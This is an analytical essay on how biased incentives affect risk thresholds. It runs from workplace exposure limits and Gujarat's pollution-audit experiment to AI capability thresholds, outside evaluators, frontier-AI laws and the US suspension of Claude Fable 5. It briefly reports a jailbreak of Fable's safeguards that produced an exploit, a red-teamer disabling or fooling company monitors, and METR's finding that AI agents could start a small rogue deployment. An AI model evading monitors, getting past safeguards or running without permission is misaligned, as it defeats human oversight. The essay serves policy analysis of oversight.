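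The committee had a practical reason to involve companies, which held most of the data. Before 1971 the federal government did not regulate hazards in most workplaces, and state agencies had few staff and little money. Universities depended on industry for research funds. Stokinger repeatedly asked companies for data, and in 1969 he called what the chemical industry had supplied on new substances "pathetic". AI developers similarly hold most of the relevant data today.

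The history of the arsenic limit shows how slowly evidence of harm can correct a threshold. In 1948 ACGIH raised the limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre without explaining why. That year, researchers published strong evidence that workers in an arsenic factory were getting lung and skin cancer. In 1961 the medical director of a smelting company sent Stokinger a confidential report that seemed to show no harm, and the committee cited the company's experience in support of the limit. The director's work, published in 1963, showed that the company's workers had more lung cancer than other men in the state. The government set a limit of 10 micrograms in 1978, thirty years after the first strong evidence.

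Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, used the studies of human exposure that ACGIH's committee had cited to check whether its limits protected "nearly all workers", as it promised. In the studies behind the 1976 limits, 17% of people exposed at or below the limit had suffered ill effects, and in those behind the 1986 limits, 14% had. These rates are hard to reconcile with the promise.

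These averages depend heavily on a few large studies. Workers exposed to quartz dust make up half of the people affected in the 1986 data, and without them the figure would be about 9%. Most groups were very small, with a median of about ten people, and some of the effects were mild, such as a sore throat. But the problem extended beyond quartz and beyond mild effects. For chlorine dioxide, the committee had set a limit of 0.1 parts per million to prevent irritation and possibly bronchitis. One of the studies it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers who breathed less than that.

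Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's conclusions with those of the original researchers for 28 substances. For 21 of them, researchers had already reported ill effects at exposures below the limit. The conclusions clearly agreed for only five.

Roach and Rappaport found that, in the 1986 data, differences in the exposures measured in the cited studies accounted for 61% of the variation in the limits. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in those studies. They concluded that the committee had probably chosen levels it thought industry could achieve, or had already achieved.

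The correlation alone is weak evidence for this. Companies may already have controlled very poisonous chemicals more strictly than mild ones, in which case even limits based purely on health would be lower where exposures were lower. The 21 substances with known effects below the limit are stronger evidence. Stokinger had also been fairly open about his approach. In 1968 he argued that industrial experience allowed "realistic" limits without the large safety factors that he said led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes".

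ACGIH replied to both papers and insisted that the criticisms were inaccurate, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011). Roach and Rappaport quote a defence of the limits by Stokinger, who claimed in 1988 that in more than 40 years there had been no case of serious health effects where exposures stayed at or below them. The committee's chairman at the time said the limits were recommendations based on health and published science, and that they might not protect some unusually sensitive workers. ACGIH printed a similar warning in its booklet every year.

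Stokinger's claim is hard to believe, given how far some of the limits later fell. The limit for benzene dropped from 100 parts per million in an early list to 10 in 1988, and the limit for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5. A committee can lower a limit purely as a precaution, but the studies that Roach and Rappaport found, which the committee itself had cited, contained evidence that the old limits had hurt people.

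Critics also disagreed about whether ACGIH had reformed. In a 1993 article, Rappaport credited it with formal procedures against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, replied that members still didn't have to disclose their consulting income, even to ACGIH. They added that its new edition had removed the references to unpublished company data but kept the limits based on them. If so, the change made the limits harder to criticise but no safer. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) requires limits to rest on peer-reviewed literature and data summaries and describes a process free of conflicts of interest. These are the right aims, but stating them doesn't show how well the committee meets them.

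### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat the government set the pollution limits, so industry couldn't choose limits that suited it. But many plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. People living near the plants breathed the pollution but had no say in who the auditor was. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

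Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
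- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians visited some of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had technicians repeat some of the measurements made under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit, although the true emissions were usually higher. An auditor who wanted to please a client could report any number below the limit, and one just below it may have looked more believable than a very low one.

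Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so better training would not have solved the problem.

The plants also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with plants under the old system, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Both groups faced the same limits, so the plants seem to have responded to the greater risk that the regulator would learn their true emissions.

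The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't say exactly how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get a smaller effect. The experiment also covered one state for two years, and auditors and plants might find ways round the new system over a longer period. But random assignment makes it very unlikely that the difference between the two groups arose by chance or because cleaner plants chose the new system. The experiment is much stronger evidence about incentives than the history of workplace limits, where nobody can test what the committee would have decided without the company employees.

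The back-checks also show that calibration doesn't always require waiting for harm. A technician could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, without counting the neighbours who fell ill. A regulator can learn from this whether the reading is accurate, but not whether the limit is low enough to protect people.

### Conditions for calibrating an AI threshold

AI testing resembles Gujarat's old audits in two ways. The testers usually work for the company that would pay for an alarm, and they compare their results with a threshold they know in advance. In Gujarat, this combination produced a cluster of readings just below the limit. Anthropic's result of 1.97 in its trial with biology experts, against a warning level of 2, would fit such a cluster, but a single result is no evidence of manipulation, since capabilities rise gradually and some honest results will fall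 just short. Duflo and her colleagues could recognise a pattern because they had reports from hundreds of plants and independent measurements to compare them with.

AI developers don't have hundreds of cases. In the invented example used earlier, a developer that counted the costs to everyone missed 1.4% of dangerous models, while one that counted only its own costs missed 24%. To rule out a 24% miss rate with 95% confidence, an observer would have to see a developer catch 11 dangerous models in a row, even if every miss came to light. If one model in ten is dangerous, this would take about 110 models, or 22 years at five major models a year. The tests, the models and the safeguards would all have changed long before then.

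AI developers also rarely learn whether an alarm was correct. When a radiologist recalls a woman after a mammogram, further tests show whether she has cancer. No comparable test shows whether a model that triggered safeguards would have been dangerous without them.

Developers could still copy the back-checks by letting an independent team repeat their tests on the same model. This would show whether the developer had reported its score honestly and tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities, but not whether the cut-off was in the right place. ACGIH's critics mostly complained about where the limits were set, and workers would have been at risk even if every factory had measured its air perfectly.

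Data on outcomes could become useful for cyberattacks sooner than for other dangers, because victims often investigate attacks. If developers and victims shared enough information to trace attacks to particular models, a developer could count how often criminals had used a model that it had judged below its threshold. It could then estimate its misses, but it would still know little about its false alarms.

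## What outside evaluators, governments and laws decide

An outside team that wants to repeat a developer's tests usually needs the developer's permission to access the model and to publish its findings. Even with both permissions, the team may have no say in where the threshold is set or whether the model is released. Few outside parties have more than two of these four powers: seeing the evidence, publishing a disagreement, setting the threshold and stopping a release.

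| Outside party | See the evidence | Publish a disagreement | Set the threshold or stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, inside Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Yes, with redactions in agreed categories | No |
| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | Yes, with redactions | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | It publishes some results | No |
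| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that companies agree to share | It has no duty to publish | No, but its parent department can use export controls |
| European Commission | It can demand documents and test models | Yes | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR has had more access than most outside evaluators. In February and March 2026 it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which AI systems run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

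The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. But each company could still leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Each could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

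The more serious weakness is that a company could withdraw without the report disclosing it. If six companies had taken part and the two with the worst results had withdrawn, the report would have looked the same as if only four had joined. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot check.

METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement, including about which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

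METR can still disagree in public, as it did in May over Anthropic's evidence on automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had read five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version, as well as a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. But Anthropic did not have to change its conclusion.

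METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees. Its funders include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. If a company cut off its access, METR could still pay its staff, but they would have much less to evaluate.

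### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with about the same access as its employees. Apollo was preparing to become one, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but a test just before release does come too late if a model causes harm during development.

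METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. An outsider who could only send prompts to a finished model would not have found this.

In September Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the contract talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

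Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluator unusually strong rights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six members, who can see almost everything except user data, legal material and model architecture details. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can request redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. These terms are narrower than those for METR's November study of AI-accelerated research. But Anthropic still regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and evidence about the speed of its research may well include both.

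Other evaluators get weaker terms. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms it has not worked with before. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consultancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Like the auditors under Gujarat's old system, Accenture has a client that chose it, pays it and can replace it, though it may still do honest work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

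OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

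Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This is better than a plain veto, because OpenAI must either confirm an awkward fact or be seen to withhold it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

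The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals could limit what evaluators learn, whatever the reason for them.

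OpenAI's first assessments mostly examine whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and whether the company's safeguards would catch that misbehavior. They do not focus on whether a model has reached High or Critical, so OpenAI will still make its threshold decisions without an outside judgment.

### What the law leaves to the developer

Lawmakers have also mostly left capability thresholds to developers. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that require companies to explain how they manage severe risks, but none sets the capability at which a company must act.

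| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the main duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same large developers as in California |
| Who defines the capability threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer |
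| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's emergency services office receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | An office in the state's financial regulator receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
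| Position in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Companies can choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code names the dangers they must consider, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that signs must divide each danger into tiers, decide which tiers are acceptable and justify its choice. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. The company makes the first proposal, and the AI Office can then question its reasoning.

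California defines the harm it wants to prevent. As Anterola and colleagues summarise it, a catastrophic risk is one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the developer decides which capability would create such a risk, how to test for it and what score is too high. Once it has published these choices in a framework, it has to follow them. The state can therefore penalise a developer for ignoring its own threshold, but can't easily penalise it for choosing a lenient one.

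A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it expects a model to cross a threshold, it can reword the threshold first and explain the change afterwards. The law helps by making false statements about catastrophic risk more dangerous for the company. But it also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a broken promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to prove than a broken promise to act at a score of 80%.

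California's penalty is small compared with the cost of an alarm. By the rough estimate given earlier, a two-week delay to every new model could cost Anthropic up to $0.9 billion over a quarter, or 900 times the largest fine for one violation. The European fine is more proportionate, at up to $1.8 billion for a company with an annual turnover of $60 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, so its formal powers are the strongest, but it has had them for only a few months.

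### The American testing framework

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised a framework for the tests by early August but kept it confidential. Outsiders didn't know what standards the models had to meet. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say who had taken part.

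Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". But he didn't explain what the government had tested or what result would have worried it.

Officials have good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on questions it had seen, and detailed weapons questions might help an attacker. These reasons don't apply to the names of the participants or to a general description of what would lead officials to ask for a delay. Secrecy also lets officials change a threshold without anyone outside noticing, as companies could if they kept their frameworks private.

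CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for the American government. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Taxpayers fund both, so neither loses a client if it reports unfavorable results. But both usually need a company's cooperation to test a model before release, and neither can stop the release by itself.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government has other ways to stop a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

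The government learned of Amazon's report, which CyberScoop also says is what alarmed the administration. On the evening of 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

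Anthropic complied but disputed the decision the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the order gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

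Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker little new help, but weaker evidence about what else an attacker might have got from Fable with the same method. They also come from the company that wanted the model back on sale. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's testers did not share the alarm, at least by the end of June.

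Part of the dispute was about a guard band, a safety margin that Anthropic had deliberately built into Fable's filters. The filters blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would have to get through this margin before it reached anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, Amazon had got into the margin but no further. If governments treat every breach of a margin as a breach of the limit, developers will have a reason to narrow their margins, or at least to say less about them.

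The alarm mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic couldn't sell its newest models for almost three weeks, though its account gives no figure for the loss, and people who had built work around Fable had to switch to something else. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter has the lasting effect of stopping more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Almost none of this affected the government. Amazon may have lost a little, since it sells access to Fable through its cloud service.

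The suspension also made it harder for other companies to treat a government request as optional. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited the model to a small group of trusted partners but objected to making such a process the long-term default. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to the request, because it had just seen the government take a rival's product off the market with at most a few hours' notice.

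Anthropic concluded that governments need a standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily people could find it. Fable's jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, but if the government adopts them, companies that lose money from a recall will have helped decide when a recall is justified.

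### Regulators and the cost of delay

A regulator that doesn't bear the losses from false alarms may raise too many. If officials allow a product that kills people, the victims can be identified and the officials may face an inquiry, but people who would have benefited from a delayed product may never know it. Officials therefore have a self-interested reason to set the threshold too low, while developers have one to set it too high.

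The table uses the earlier invented example to show how much loss each bias causes. It gives the total loss from errors across 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. A miss counts as 100 units in both columns. A false alarm counts as 1 unit if it leads only to extra filters and 10 if it leads to a halt.

| Who chooses the cut-off | Extra filters | A halt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the costs | 660 | 3,000 |
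| A developer that bears 5% of the cost of a miss | 2,490 | 6,800 |
| A regulator that bears 5% of the cost of a false alarm | 860 | 6,400 |

The regulator's bias does little harm when the measure is inexpensive, since applying filters to every safe model would cost only 900, but when the measure is a halt, the regulator does almost as much damage as the developer. The 5% shares are again invented, but the comparison suggests that officials need to count the cost of delay much more carefully before they suspend a model than before they ask for better filters.

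People often make this complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The usual standard for a clinical trial allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines the complaint by calculating what that chance should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The calculation minimises the expected harm to patients from approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do, using data on the burden of each disease to estimate that harm.

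For pancreatic cancer, the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual standard. Patients with a deadly disease and no good treatment lose little by trying a useless drug, but a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly and has other treatments, the best figure was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax.

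The mixed result fits a simpler explanation than fear of blame, which is that one standard can't suit diseases that do very different amounts of harm. Fear of blame alone should make the standard too strict for all of them. The calculation may also overstate how rigid the FDA is, because the agency can be more flexible about drugs for serious diseases. For AI, the result is an argument against using one standard of proof for every danger and every measure.

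Drug regulators also have two advantages over AI regulators. A trial measures directly whether patients get better, and the harm falls mostly on the same patients whether the regulator approves a bad drug or delays a good one. Delaying a frontier model hurts its users, while missing a dangerous capability may hurt people who don't use the model, and nobody has a good measurement of either harm.

### A common minimum threshold

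Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all frontier developers and a shared way of measuring it. A company could set a stricter threshold but not a looser one.

A common floor would mainly remove competitive pressure. At present, a company that adds safeguards at a low score may lose customers to a rival that waits for a higher one, and because the two run different tests, the rival can claim to be just as careful. With a floor, both would have to act at the same point. A company would also have less reason to relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, since the rival would be breaking the same rule.

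The proposal is more developed for some dangers than for others. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its past trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They believe this already covers what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean by their thresholds. For cyberattacks, they found nothing at Anthropic or Google DeepMind that corresponds to OpenAI's Critical level, so they don't think a common floor is possible yet.

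Developers would still pay for false alarms under a floor. Every developer would lose money if the floor were too strict, so they would share an interest in a lenient one. They would also hold most of the data needed to set it, and a developer could still stay below it through weak elicitation unless someone else ran the tests. Anterola and colleagues accept that outsiders could enforce a floor only if an oversight body had the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

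### Graded audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the whole company rather than a single model. They define four AI Assurance Levels for how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. Level 4 would rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think anyone can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

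The levels would make it harder for a company to present a light check as a thorough one. If auditors could choose their own tests and examine training records, as the paper recommends, a developer would also gain less from weak elicitation or a scoring rule that favors it. An audit's conclusions would expire when the model or its safeguards changed enough to invalidate them.

Auditors can have bad incentives too. Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would standardise contract terms so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

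The paper is less definite about payment. It calls for exploring alternatives "urgently" but doesn't make central payment a condition of the audits. Gujarat's experiment suggests that central payment, along with random assignment of auditors, could matter a great deal. Random assignment would be harder to arrange when only a few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that already do this kind of evaluation, including METR and Apollo. They know the practical difficulties well but might also gain from a rule that required more audits.

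The auditors would check each company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. If all three left the threshold to the developer, a company with a lenient threshold could pass even a thorough audit. A common minimum standard for thresholds would give the auditors something firmer to check against, and the audits would make it harder for companies to report a false score.
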